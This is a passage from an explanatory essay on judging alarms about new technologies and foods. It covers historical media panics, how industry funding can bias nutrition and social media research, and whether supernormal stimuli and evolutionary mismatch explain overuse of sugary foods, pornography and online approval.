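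People had similar worries about women who listened to soap operas. Time's *Radio* describes a Manhattan psychiatrist, Louis Berg, who took up the subject after some patients relapsed while following the serials. His research was largely listening to two of them for three weeks. The radio researcher Herta Herzog called it urgent to find out how the serials affected their listeners, but warned that this would be hard, because researchers would have to study the content closely and find out which women listened and which didn't. Lazarsfeld and Stanton's *Radio Research 1942-1943* included both kinds of work, with a study of the listeners by Herzog and one of the serials' content by Rudolf Arnheim. Stanton was a vice-president of CBS, which broadcast one of the two serials Berg studied.

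*Chills and thrills* (Dennis, 1998) reviewed the articles of the 1930s and 1940s on radio "thrillers" and children, and found that the experts relied heavily on psychoanalytic ideas, with little research to support them. Psychologists began to study media violence seriously only after television arrived. The worry about radio faded once television became popular, although researchers had not settled the question.

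The alarm about comic books had a bigger effect. In *Seduction of the Innocent* (1954), the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham argued from case studies that comics contributed to juvenile delinquency. According to the SF Encyclopedia entry *Wertham, Fredric*, the Senate held televised hearings that year, and publishers adopted the Comics Code, a system of self-censorship.

Wertham's files became widely available in 2010, and Carol Tilley, who taught library science at the University of Illinois, compared them with the book. University of Illinois' *BAM! WAP! KA-POW! Library prof bops doc who K.O.’d comic book industry* gives several examples of what Tilley found:

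- Wertham presented a 13-year-old offender as a devotee of Batman. According to the notes, the boy preferred Superman and war comics, and had himself been a victim of abuse.
- A 15-year-old named Carlisle talked about comics that explained how to commit burglaries. In the book, Carlisle's remarks seem to come from five different boys. Wertham left out Carlisle's comment that movies had helped him learn about robbery.
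- Wertham blamed comics for the truancy of a 13-year-old, Dorothy, without mentioning that she belonged to a gang, had a reading disability and had run away from home. Wertham had never met her.

Boing Boing (2013) reports that Tilley found some of the evidence unaltered. But even accurate case notes would have proved little. More than 90% of American children read comics, so about 90% of delinquents would have read them even if comics had no effect. Wertham needed to compare delinquents with other children. Tilley's discovery discredits his evidence of harm, but without such a comparison it isn't evidence that comics were harmless.

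The dispute over violent video games produced far more research. In a typical experiment, students played a violent or a nonviolent game and then chose how loud a noise to blast at an opponent. Psychologists such as Craig Anderson and Brad Bushman concluded that violent games make players more aggressive. Christopher Ferguson, now a leading skeptic about social media harm, was among those who replied that noise blasts are a poor measure of real violence.

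In 2018 Anna Prescott and colleagues pooled 24 studies that had followed more than 17,000 young people. Those who played violent games were slightly more physically aggressive later, with a standardized effect of about 0.08 after adjustment. The next year, Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein studied about 1,000 British teenagers and found no link between violent games and aggression as rated by parents or carers. The American Psychological Association said in 2020 that there was too little evidence to link the games to violent behavior, but that they were associated with milder aggression such as yelling and pushing.

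Youth violence in the United States also fell steeply after the mid-1990s, while games became more popular and more realistic. This is good evidence that games did not cause a wave of violence, but it is little help in judging whether they cause yelling and pushing. So whether the alarm was false depends on which harm people feared.

### The Sisyphean cycle of technology panics

Orben named this pattern after Sisyphus, the king in Greek myth who must roll a boulder uphill forever. The cycle has four stages:

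1. **Panic creation.** A new technology becomes popular, especially with children, and people connect it with some social change that already worries them. They tend to assume that technology shapes society and that society can do little to steer it. In one survey, 53% of policymakers agreed that technology is a force nobody can stop.
2. **Political outsourcing.** Politicians gain by standing up to an industry on behalf of children, and may prefer this to tackling harder problems such as inequality. They leave the search for solutions to scientists, who gain funding and prestige.
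3. **Wheel reinvention.** Researchers have no shared theory of how media affect people, so they start again. They first ask whether the technology harms children in general, and only later study differences between children and between kinds of content.
4. **No progress and a new panic.** The evidence comes too slowly to guide policy. Then a newer technology arrives, and the public, politicians and researchers turn to that instead.

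The third stage describes research on social media fairly well. In 1933 a group of American studies had already considered how the effects of movies depended on a child's age, sex, experience and predispositions. Many social media researchers began by studying total screen time and have only recently concentrated on how teenagers differ.

If Orben is right about the fourth stage, concern about a technology ends because people find something new to worry about, so the fact that nobody now fears radio is weak evidence that radio was safe. People's own experience may also affect which technologies they worry about. Protzko and Schooler, in *What I Didn't Grow Up With Is Dangerous*, study why each generation worries about different technologies, and say explicitly that they make no claim about whether any of these technologies does harm.

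Orben doesn't use the cycle to dismiss concern about social media either. Orben expects someone to eventually invent a seriously harmful technology, if nobody has yet, and wants researchers to be able to recognize it quickly. In a later article, Orben and a co-author said that research on digital harms is too slow for governments to hold technology companies to account, according to the University of Cambridge.

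### A later check on television and early video games

Researchers rarely go back to test an old alarm, but some did in 2026, using an American survey called Add Health. They used data on 11,054 people who had reported as adolescents in 1996 how many hours a week they watched television and videos and played video games. They looked at 38 measures of these people's health and well-being about 12 years later. They adjusted for the adolescents' screen time, health and family circumstances a year before the 1996 survey, so the results show what followed when screen time rose.

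Most associations were null. An increase of about 20 hours a week predicted a 6% higher risk of using illegal drugs, a slightly weaker sense of control over life (0.05 SD), slightly more physical wear from stress (0.04 SD) and a 3% lower chance of getting preventive health care. With 38 measures, about two would pass the usual significance test by chance. None of these four passed the stricter test researchers use when checking many outcomes at once.

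This is good evidence that a year of heavier viewing did not do large, lasting damage to the average teenager. It is much weaker evidence about heavy viewing throughout childhood, because the researchers adjusted for earlier viewing. The survey also recorded hours rather than content, and none of the 38 measures covered violence, the harm that critics of television feared most. For depressive symptoms, the margin of error ran from −0.02 to 0.04 SD, which does not rule out a lasting effect as small as the associations in today's screen-time surveys.

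Orben (2019), in *Teens, Screens and Well-Being*, cites an older study of children in Norwich, England, before and after they had television at home. The study found that television did not make them more aggressive.

Television may have done other kinds of harm. In a trial that Thomas Robinson published in 1999, one of two California elementary schools taught children to cut back on television, videos and video games. Over the school year, those children gained less weight for their height than children at the other school. Each group had only one school, so the result is suggestive rather than conclusive.

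A small harm from radio would have been almost impossible to detect at the time. If listening had lowered children's well-being by 0.05 SD, a typical effect size in today's disputes, a study would have needed more than 6,000 listeners and as many nonlisteners to detect it reliably. Preston studied hundreds of children. Nonlisteners were also scarce, because about nine in ten New York households had a radio by 1936.

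### Which past alarms to count

The appeal to history relies on a reference class, a group of past cases similar to the present one. If most alarms in the class were false, this one probably is too, unless evidence shows it is different. Insurers estimate risks this way, but they have good records and choose their cases before they know what result they want.

People who cite past panics usually have neither advantage. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, criticizes the same argument when people use it to dismiss the dangers of artificial intelligence. He points out that people worried too little about tobacco and leaded gasoline, and doubts that anyone has counted needless alarms and neglected dangers to see which are more common. Anyone who looks for failed alarms will find some, even if neglected dangers are more common.

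People usually remember an alarm as a panic only if it turned out to be wrong. The alarm over lead paint was justified, so they remember it as public health. A history of moral panics will therefore leave out most of the alarms that turned out to be right.

The nearest thing to a count of false alarms concerns health and the environment. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that other writers had described as overreactions. Only four met their definition of a false positive, including warning labels on the sweetener saccharin and the mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976. About a third were real risks, such as acid rain, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled.

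These figures don't show that false alarms are rare. Hansen and Tickner counted a case only if regulators had acted on it, so they excluded the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Cox (2007) also objects in *Regulatory False Positives* that they labeled some highly uncertain risks as real. But even if they misjudged many cases, lists of false alarms evidently contain some true alarms.

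It is also unclear which class social media belongs in. Instagram is a new medium, like radio and comic books, but it is also a product that earns more when people use it more, like cigarettes and slot machines. The second class looks much more worrying, but it also includes commercial radio and television, because broadcasters sold their audiences' attention to advertisers, such as the soap companies that sponsored soap operas.

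A defender of the comparison with slot machines could say that a radio station broadcast the same serial to everyone, whereas Instagram adapts to what holds each user's attention and is still available in bed at midnight. This difference is real, and it makes other products that adapt to each user a more relevant comparison than radio. But the long-term effects of very few such products are known, so they provide less evidence.

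The history of media alarms is mostly irrelevant to food disputes. Past alarms about food include those about saccharin, but also those about trans fats, which do cause heart disease.

People can also disagree about whether a particular alarm was right. Someone who asks whether it came true will count more successes than someone who asks whether the technology did more harm than good. The blogger algon33 argues in *the doomers were right* that many famous predictions partly came true. Machines did put textile workers out of work, and books did make people memorize less, but later generations accepted these losses because they valued the benefits more. Some of the post's other examples are doubtful, such as the claim that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works.

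### How far history should change the estimate

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 2 in 10 past alarms were right, and that evidence like the present evidence about screens is three times as likely to turn up if the harm is real as if it isn't, say 60% of the time rather than 20%. Of 100 such alarms, 20 would be right and 80 wrong. The evidence would turn up for 12 of the right ones and 16 of the wrong ones, so the chance that the present alarm is right would be 12 out of 28, or about 43%.

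The result depends on both the starting point and the strength of the evidence:

| Share of past alarms that were right | Evidence equally likely either way | Three times likelier if harm is real | Ten times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 25% | 53% |
| 2 in 10 | 20% | 43% | 71% |
| 5 in 10 | 50% | 75% | 91% |

A poor record of past alarms is a good reason to start out skeptical and to ask for more than anecdotes, but strong evidence can outweigh it. Even if only 1 in 10 past alarms had been right, evidence ten times as likely if the harm is real as if it isn't would make harm slightly more likely than not. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), an essay on why people so often expect technology to destroy civilization, also accepts that each prediction must be assessed separately from the general pattern.

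The share of past alarms that were right is also very uncertain. If 2 out of 10 alarms in a random sample had been right, the true share could plausibly be from about 2.5% to 56%. Starting from that range, evidence three times as likely if the harm is real as if it isn't would put the chance of harm between 7% and 79%. The uncertainty is even greater because the famous panics aren't a random sample.

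History may be more useful for judging which evidence to trust. Preston found that children who listened to more radio were more nervous and slept worse, much as surveys now find for heavy users of social media. If such correlations appear whether or not an alarm is justified, finding another shouldn't much change how likely it seems that social media is harmful. Radio's critics had no evidence comparable to the experiments in which thousands of people left Facebook, or to the comparison of colleges before and after Facebook arrived.

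## Who pays for the research, and does it bias the results?

People who think social media or processed food is harmful often dismiss a reassuring study because a company paid for it. Companies and their defenders reply that the critics have careers, books and lawsuits at stake. Both sides are often right that the other has a financial interest, but it is harder to tell how much that interest changes the results.

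### How funding can bias research without fraud

A company can influence what researchers find without anyone inventing data. *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?* (Teimouri, Sievert and colleagues, 2026) cites a framework in which this can happen at every stage, from choosing the question to publishing the results.

In the late 1960s the Sugar Research Foundation, a trade group, put $12,000 into a British project on tooth decay, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*. Chocolate and candy makers paid for most of the project. The researchers were looking for an enzyme that would break up dental plaque and for a vaccine against decay. Either would have been useful, but both would have let people go on eating sugar, and the researchers did not study what would happen if children ate less of it.

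Researchers also have to choose what to measure. In a study of a sugary drink, they can ask participants about their hunger after an hour or weigh them after a year. An app may appear to help users if researchers measure friendship but harm them if researchers measure sleep.

A funder can decide which results to publish. Suppose an app lowers well-being by 0.10 SD, and the company runs four studies that find losses of 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 and 0. If it publishes only the last two, the average published loss is 0.025 SD, a quarter of the true figure, even though both studies were reported accurately. The Sugar Research Foundation ended one rat study without publishing it, according to *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies linking sucrose to hyperlipidemia*. The study had suggested that sugar might raise levels of an enzyme that other researchers had linked to bladder cancer.

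### A comparison that favors red meat

Suppose people's LDL ("bad") cholesterol averages 130 after a month of eating steak, 128 after a month of chicken and 120 after a month of beans. A trial that can detect only differences of 5 points or more will show a difference between steak and beans but not between steak and chicken. A beef trade group that pays only for trials against chicken will therefore keep getting results that are both accurate and reassuring.

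The choice of comparison food seems to have affected the results of research on red meat. In 2025 López-Moreno, Fresán and Marchena-Giráldez, in *Industry study sponsorship and conflicts of interest*, reviewed 44 trials of unprocessed red meat and risk factors for heart disease. None of the 29 trials with ties to the meat industry had an unfavorable result, but 11 of the 15 independent trials did. Red meat made no clear difference in 16 of 23 comparisons with other animal protein, but did worse in 7 of 10 comparisons with plant protein. Those seven trials must all have been independent, so at most three of the 29 industry trials can have compared red meat with plant protein.

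Harvard epidemiologist Walter Willett accepts that nobody can prove the researchers left out these comparisons on purpose, according to Oman Observer's *Is red meat bad for your heart?* (2025). A trial comparing steak with chicken is also a fair test of whether to replace steak with chicken. It misleads people only when someone cites it as evidence that steak is fine for the heart.

### The sugar industry documents

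In 2016 Cristin Kearns and two colleagues described letters about a 1967 review in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The Sugar Research Foundation had paid two Harvard nutritionists, Mark Hegsted and Robert McGandy, $6,500 to write it, or about $48,000 in 2016 dollars. According to *How the sugar industry artificially sweetened Harvard research* (Bailey, 2016), the foundation's research director, John Hickson, explained what the review should cover and sent at least five articles that threatened the industry. Hegsted blamed a delay on having to rebut new papers against sugar by researchers in Iowa. Hickson called the final draft "quite what we had in mind". The review recommended changing only fat and cholesterol intake to prevent heart disease, and did not disclose the foundation's funding.

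The historians David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer deny that there was a "sugar conspiracy". CUNY SPH's *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat* (2018) summarizes their case. Hegsted's team had just finished a study in which saturated fat raised cholesterol and sugar had little effect. The dairy industry had paid for that study, and the result was unfavorable to butter. Most experts already blamed fat, and journals did not yet require authors to disclose industry funding.

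Kearns, Schmidt and Apollonio (2018), in *The sugar industry's influence on policy*, replied that the review used a double standard in judging the evidence against sugar. They also said they had never concluded that the review changed the course of nutrition policy. But Stanton Glantz, who co-wrote both the 2016 paper and the reply, had told Bailey that the review delayed a scientific consensus on sugar and heart disease "for decades".

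Johns and Oppenheimer answered that nobody has shown the review would have been different without the money. This is a good reply to the charge that the industry bought Hegsted's opinion. But a funder can also bias research by paying scientists who already agree with it to write more.

### Nutrition research sorted by funding

*Financial Conflicts of Interest and Reporting Bias* (Bes-Rastrollo, Schulze and colleagues, 2013) covers 17 reviews of whether sugary drinks cause weight gain. One review reached different conclusions for adults and children, so there were 18 conclusions. Two researchers classified them without knowing who had paid for the reviews.

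| | Found a link with weight gain | Found no clear link | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties to the food industry | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| No such ties | 10 | 2 | 12 |

Reviews with industry ties were five times as likely as those without to find no clear link. With so few reviews, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 19. The reviews also provided fewer than 18 independent judgments, because one lead author wrote two of the reviews with industry ties and another wrote two of those without.

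The reviewers disagreed partly about how much evidence is enough. A 2011 review by authors with ties to Coca-Cola and PepsiCo said the evidence did not show conclusively that sweetened drinks had "uniquely contributed to obesity". A 2006 review without such ties said more research was needed but there was already enough evidence to discourage people from consuming sweetened drinks, which is compatible with the 2011 conclusion.

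Other researchers have found similar gaps. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes an analysis of experiments on milk, juice and soft drinks. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* (Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero) examined reviews of artificially sweetened drinks and weight. Teimouri and colleagues examined 500 studies of meat and health.

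| Source | What they counted | With industry funding or ties | Without, or with mixed funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katan | Experiments with an unfavorable result | 0 of 16 | 7 of 19 |
| Mandrioli and colleagues | Reviews with favorable results | 3 of 4 | 1 of 23 |
| Teimouri and colleagues | Studies with a favorable conclusion | 54 of 78 | 28 of 323 |

Teimouri and colleagues write that studies with industry ties were 16 times more likely to favor meat, but 16 is an odds ratio. Meat was favored in 69% of studies with industry ties and 9% of those without, so studies with ties were about eight times as likely to favor it. Some of that gap may come from the choice of question, since a study of the protein in beef is more likely to favor meat than a study of beef and cancer, regardless of who pays for it.

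Broader reviews have found weaker effects. Chartres, Fabbri and Bero (2016), in *Association of Industry Sponsorship With Outcomes of Nutrition Studies*, pooled eight reports covering 340 studies. Favorable conclusions were 1.31 times as likely with industry sponsorship, but the margin of error, 0.99 to 1.72, just includes 1, which would mean no effect. *A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research* cites an estimate that industry-funded studies report only 3.2% more positive findings. Counting positive findings may miss much of the bias, because a soda company may prefer a study that finds no harm.

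The average effect of sponsorship in nutrition research is therefore probably modest. It may be larger when critics say the sponsor's product causes harm, since the sponsor then has more to lose.

### Industry ties in social media research

Social media companies can influence research by controlling the data as well as paying for studies. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) cites articles on Facebook's threat to a New York University project that studied political ads, and on researchers' loss of access to Twitter data.

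*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. It checked whether any author had recently worked for Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, received money from them or collaborated with their staff. At least one author had such a tie in 49% of the articles, but only 20% of the articles revealed a tie to readers. Of the 227 articles that declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie that the journals' rules cover.

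This definition is broad enough to include an author who once wrote a paper with a Microsoft researcher, even if the new article is about Instagram. Only 21% of authors had any tie, but an article counts if even one of its authors has one. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also estimate that about 80% of the articles had a tie through an author, editor or reviewer. To get that figure, they had to assume that anonymous reviewers have ties as often as the 82 whose names were public.

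The study found that ties to the companies were especially common in research on why people share misinformation, and rare in research on how the platforms work. This fits the worry that companies draw attention to users' choices and away from product design. In research on mental health, ties were about as common as in the whole sample. The study didn't test whether articles with ties reached conclusions that suited the companies, so it is weaker evidence of bias than the nutrition reviews.

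### The 2020 election studies and Meta's unpublished research

The large experiment in which people left Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 election was part of a joint project between Meta and outside academics. Meta did not pay the academics, who had the final say over the papers' content, but its staff ran the experiments and handled the raw data. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, wrote in 2023 that the work was trustworthy but not a model for future collaborations, because the academics were independent only by Meta's permission.

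In another of the project's experiments, some users saw posts in chronological order instead of the order chosen by Facebook's algorithm, and their political attitudes barely changed. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues objected that Meta had temporarily changed the algorithm around the election to show less misinformation. If so, the experiment compared the chronological feed with an algorithmic feed that contained less misinformation than usual. The original paper said its findings might not hold outside an election campaign, but readers also needed to know about the changes to the algorithm.

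The experiment on leaving Facebook is less open to suspicion of funding bias because it found that people felt slightly better without Facebook, though Meta can still point out that the improvement was small.

Meta also did research that it did not publish. In a court filing that became public in November 2025, American school districts suing the company described its 2020 experiment in which people felt better after a week off Facebook. They say that Meta ended the project, and that one employee worried that keeping quiet about the results would look like what the tobacco industry had done. Meta spokesman Andy Stone replied that the company stopped the study because its method was flawed, and that it had spent years making its products safer for teenagers.

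Participants' expectations may well have distorted the results, but many published experiments have the same weakness. If Meta had published this one, other researchers could have judged it. The school districts' lawyers also select their evidence, quoting the documents that help their case.

### Interests on the other side

Mela (2024), in *Conflicts of Interest in Nutrition*, argues that nutrition researchers worry too much about industry money and too little about other interests. A scientist who has spent years warning about an ingredient can lose status and grants if it turns out to be safe, yet usually declares no conflict of interest. Mela worked for Unilever until 2019 and has since advised several food companies, so this argument suits Mela's own interests. It is still a good one, and there are several examples:

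- Lawyers usually pay expert witnesses on both sides, and have little reason to hire one who disagrees with them. Lawyers preparing a case against vaccine makers paid the British doctor Andrew Wakefield more than £400,000. His 1998 paper, which started the false alarm about vaccines and autism, did not disclose that he was working with them.
- Jonathan Haidt's *The Anxious Generation* is a bestseller. Skeptics sell books too, and Christopher Ferguson co-wrote one against the alarm over violent video games.
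- People who treat food addiction could gain patients if it became an official diagnosis. The organizers of the 2025 consensus on food addiction excluded anyone who worked for food or drug companies, but not people with this interest.
- Bloomberg Philanthropies, which campaigns for taxes on sugary drinks, helped pay for research on whether Mexico's tax reduced sales.
- Rival industries also pay for research. Competitors of the sweetener industry funded four of the reviews that Mandrioli and colleagues examined, and all four reached unfavorable conclusions about artificially sweetened drinks.

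Researchers' commitment to a theory may affect their results even when no money is involved. Mela cites an analysis of research on Nutri-Score, a food label, which found that the label's developers reported overwhelmingly positive results and that these strongly influenced the overall evidence. This may be because the developers wanted their label to succeed, or because they knew best how to test it.

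Researchers have measured these interests much less often than industry funding, so nobody knows which causes more bias. Food and technology companies usually have far more money than their critics and can pay for many studies at once.

### When an interested party is right

In June 2026 FoodDrinkEurope, which represents European food manufacturers, published *Scientific critique of ‘ultra-processed foods’ (UPFs) classifications*, a long critique of research on ultra-processed food. It points out that neither the WHO nor the American Psychiatric Association recognizes addiction to such food as a disorder. The manufacturers would lose money if that changed, but the statement is true, and anyone can check it in their diagnostic manuals.

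The critique also correctly reports that dopamine in the milkshake study did not respond as it does to drugs. But its passage on addiction cites no study that supports the diagnosis, and doesn't mention that a condition can be real before a diagnostic manual lists it. FoodDrinkEurope says it did not finance any of the research it cites, which leaves open whether its member companies did and how it chose which research to cite.

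### How far to discount a funded study

A reader can ask how likely the funder was to get this result whether or not the product is harmful. Suppose the chance of harm is 50% before anyone reviews the evidence. If the product is harmful, an independent review finds a link 80% of the time and a company's review finds one 20% of the time. If it is harmless, they wrongly find a link 10% and 2% of the time. These are the chances of harm after one review:

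| Who paid | Review finds no clear link | Review finds a link |
|---|---|---|
| Independent funder | 18% | 89% |
| The company | 45% | 91% |

A company-funded review that finds no link between the company's product and harm barely changes the estimate of the risk, because the company would probably have got that result whether or not the product was harmful. If the review does report a link, that is strong evidence, because the company had good reason not to find one. When the product's opponents fund the review, a reported link is weak evidence and a finding of no link is strong evidence.

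A sponsored trial that finds little or no harm still deserves nearly full weight if the researchers registered their plan in advance, chose a relevant comparison and outcome, and were free to publish whatever they found. It deserves little weight if readers can't tell whether the trial met these conditions. A study's numbers are also more reliable than its written conclusion, where authors have the most room to favor a sponsor.

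Mela notes that the Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to medical reviews, advises against marking down a well-run trial just because the investigators have conflicts of interest. That is sensible when judging a single trial, but it can't reveal bias in which trials are run. Chartres and colleagues found five reports comparing the quality of industry-funded studies with that of other studies, and none found a difference. But even a flawless trial comparing steak with chicken leaves out other foods, so readers also need to consider which comparisons went unfunded.

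Discounting a study removes its support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. A reader who rejects every industry-funded review of sugary drinks still needs other evidence on whether the drinks cause weight gain. In a Dutch trial published in 2012, 641 children drank one can a day of either a sugary or a sugar-free drink for 18 months, and neither they nor the researchers knew which. The sugar-free group gained about 1 kg less on average.

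## Do evolved drives explain overuse?

The Dutch trial shows that sugary drinks make children heavier, but it doesn't explain why children like them so much. A popular answer is that humans crave sugar because they evolved where it was scarce. On this view, a can of soda is a supernormal stimulus, or superstimulus, which triggers an evolved response more strongly than any natural food does. The concept of a supernormal stimulus comes from experiments on birds.

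### Gull chicks and giant eggs

A newly hatched herring gull pecks at the red patch on its parent's yellow beak, and the parent brings up half-digested food. In the 1940s the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen and his students showed chicks model gull heads and counted the pecks. In 1950 Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck reported that chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with three white rings near its tip than at a model head, though the rod hardly looked like a gull.

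Tinbergen thought that instinctive behavior responds to only a few features of an object. In *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, Tinbergen (1948) called these features sign stimuli. Herring gulls would sit on blue, yellow or black eggs as readily as white ones, as long as the shape was right. A red wooden egg caused a conflict because its shape made the gull start to sit and its color made the gull peck. Some birds also prefer oversized eggs. In the best-known case, an oystercatcher tried to sit on a giant artificial egg instead of its own.

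In the original data from a related experiment on the color of the patch, gull chicks pecked more at a black patch than a red one, though textbooks often cite the experiment as showing that they prefer red. Tinbergen later attributed the result to having shown the red-patched model more often than the others, since chicks lose interest in things they see repeatedly. He corrected the figures without running the experiment again. Sixty years later, in *Tinbergen revisited*, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) ran it both with the red-patched model shown more often and with every model shown equally often. Chicks pecked most at red only when they saw every model equally often.

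Tinbergen was therefore right about the chicks, but he described an experiment he had never done. According to Acronym Required's *Gulled?* (2009), ten Cate found that successive retellings made the research look much more clear-cut than it was. Ten Cate also considered whether Tinbergen's expectations had influenced these accounts, according to an abstract that Machteld (2013) reprints. None of this concerns the striped rod, which other researchers have tested separately.

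### What makes a stimulus supernormal

To show that something is a superstimulus, a researcher has to identify a natural stimulus, measure the response to it, and find a stronger response to a version that exaggerates one of its features.

Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, tried this with a close relative of the herring gull. In the first experiment, 31 chicks from an incubator pecked at the striped rod 21.7 times in 30 seconds on average, and at a card model of an adult's head 17.1 times. A second experiment found a larger gap and also tested each feature of the rod by adding it to the model head:

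| Model | Pecks in 30 seconds |
|---|---|
| Ordinary head | 10.4 |
| Head with a thinner beak | 10.5 |
| Head with a longer beak | 11.1 |
| Head with more red | 13.9 |
| Head with three white stripes | 17.1 |
| Striped red rod | 20.9 |

The separate gains total about 11 pecks, close to the rod's lead of 10.5. In a third experiment the rod drew no more pecks than the ordinary head, perhaps because most of the other models had several of the rod's features and had already excited the chicks.

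The stripes mattered most, but adult gulls have no white stripes on their beaks, so the rod is not simply an exaggerated beak. Tinbergen and Perdeck had suggested that it resembles a beak seen from below, but chicks pecked no more at a model of the underside than at the ordinary head. Ross-Smith found some support for the idea that the rod instead resembles the reddish, segmented worms that parents feed to young chicks. The preference could also be an accident of how the chick's nervous system works.

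Exaggeration has limits too. Chicks pecked most at rods 3 to 4.5 mm thick, and less at much thinner or thicker ones. Species may also differ. Hailman's *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head* reports that laughing gull chicks gave a long, thin beak 20.7 pecks a minute and a normal one 26.8. The study tested only nine chicks, so the difference could be due to chance, but the result shows no sign of a supernormal response. Later studies did report one in that species.

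Tinbergen also warned that a strongly motivated animal will respond to a poor imitation. A captive robin once mated with a dead companion, but this doesn't show that robins prefer dead partners. A fair test of preference has to compare responses to the imitation and the real thing in animals that are about equally motivated.

### From gulls to people

The psychologist Deirdre Barrett extended the idea to people in the book *Supernormal Stimuli* (2010). Barrett argues that human instincts for food, sex and defending territory evolved for life on the savanna, and that modern products set them off too strongly. Other writers have since applied the argument to "likes" on social media. It needs four premises, which have had very different amounts of testing:

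| Premise | Sweet food | Pornography | Online approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People inherit a response to the natural thing | Tested and well supported | Well supported for sexual interest, less so for particular images | Fairly well supported |
| The product exaggerates it | True of some products | Plausible for variety | True of numbers only |
| People respond more strongly to the product than to the natural thing | Some evidence for fat with carbohydrate | Not properly tested | Not properly tested |
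| That stronger response causes overuse | Partly tested | Untested | Untested |

The first premise is secure for sweet food. In the 1970s Jacob Steiner found that newborns relax their faces at a sweet taste before they have ever been fed. The second premise is less obvious, because sweetness alone doesn't make soda a superstimulus. Cola is about 11% sugar, while grapes are about 16% and honey about 80%. The Hadza, who hunt and gather in Tanzania, rank honey as their favorite food. When adults taste sugar water of different strengths, average liking tends to peak at around 10% sugar and then fall, though some people like it sweeter.

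A combination of fat and carbohydrate is a better candidate. In 2018 Alexandra DiFeliceantonio and colleagues found that people would pay more for snacks containing both than for snacks containing mainly one or the other, although the snacks had equal calories and people liked them equally. This finding comes close to the third premise. But the comparison snacks weren't all natural foods, and one natural food, breast milk, contains plenty of both sugar and fat.

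Pornography offers more variety than anyone could find in a village. Several laboratory studies have found that men's arousal falls when they watch the same clip repeatedly and recovers when they see a new one. These studies compare one clip with another, so they don't test the third premise, which is about pornography and a willing partner. Someone who watches pornography alone at night may, like the captive robin, be responding to a substitute because the real thing isn't there.

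Experience can also change an inherited response. Tinbergen describes a male cichlid fish, reared alone, that courted a silvery ball. Males reared with others courted only live females. Results from inexperienced animals may therefore be a poor guide to how adults with years of experience behave.

People seem built to care about acceptance. Lisa Zadro and colleagues found in 2004 that people felt worse after being left out of a simple computer ball game, even when they knew that a computer controlled the other players. But likes exaggerate approval only in number, since two hundred people can give them at once, but without a voice, a face or a touch. By one measure, text was a weaker stimulus than speech in a 2012 experiment by Leslie Seltzer and colleagues. Girls did a stressful task and then contacted their mothers, and those who talked, in person or by phone, ended up with lower levels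 of a stress hormone than those who exchanged instant messages.

### Evolutionary mismatch

Evolutionary mismatch is the broader claim that traits suited to ancestral surroundings can fit new ones badly. For example, human ancestors lost the ability to make vitamin C, probably with little harm because they ate fruit. Sailors on long voyages later got scurvy because their food lacked the vitamin. This mismatch did not involve an exaggerated stimulus.

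A superstimulus can also exist in an environment that isn't new. Ross-Smith gives the example of the cuckoo chick, whose wide, colorful mouth and intense begging may stimulate its foster parents more than their own chicks do. Many host species have lived alongside cuckoos for a very long time.

Evidence of mismatch is easier to find. In 2006 Leslie Schulz and colleagues reported that 38% of Pima adults in Arizona had type 2 diabetes, compared with about 7% of Pima adults in a remote part of Mexico. The two groups are closely related, so their surroundings probably explain most of the difference. But the Mexican Pima also did far more physical work, so the comparison can't show that tempting food caused the difference, let alone that it was a superstimulus.

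### The just-so-story objection

In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin accused their colleagues of explaining every trait as an adaptation. They said that when one story failed, biologists invented another and accepted it because it was plausible. Some traits are by-products, which Gould and Lewontin compared to spandrels, the tapering spaces left over where arches meet beneath a dome. Artists decorated the spandrels of St. Mark's in Venice, but the architect didn't put the arches there to make room for the pictures.

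One of their examples was a study of bluebirds by David Barash, who put a stuffed male near two nests, once before the females laid eggs and twice afterward. The resident males attacked it most the first time. Barash explained that a male has most to lose from a rival before the eggs are laid, since he might end up raising another male's young. Gould and Lewontin replied that the males may have recognized the dummy when they saw it again. Barash could have checked by showing it to other males for the first time after the eggs were laid. Tinbergen's experiments with his red-patched model had the same problem.

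Critics call an explanation a just-so story if it fits the known facts but nobody has tested it against rivals. The usual evolutionary account of overuse is open to this objection. On this account, people overeat cookies because sugar was rare and those who craved it survived. If people were indifferent to cookies, someone could explain that just as easily by saying that sugar was too rare for a strong appetite to evolve, or that intense sweetness was a sign of rotting fruit. Likewise, if men ignored pornography, the explanation would be that sexual images offer no chance to reproduce.

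The evolutionary explanation also doesn't account for differences between people. If everyone inherits a taste for sugar, that taste alone can't explain why one woman finishes a package of cookies while her sister stops after two.

### Rival explanations

A better way to test the superstimulus account is to find cases where it and a simpler explanation predict different things. In practice several causes may operate together, so these are predictions for each account on its own:

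| Rival explanation | Test | Rival predicts | Superstimulus account predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Make cookies cost as much per calorie as plain food | People stop overeating cookies | They still overeat them |
| Availability | Keep cookies in a shop ten minutes away | Few people bother | Many make the trip |
| Energy density | Serve equally tasty meals with fewer calories per gram | Calorie intake falls | People eat more to make up for it |
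| Eating speed | Make the same flavors harder to chew | People eat less | They eat about as much |
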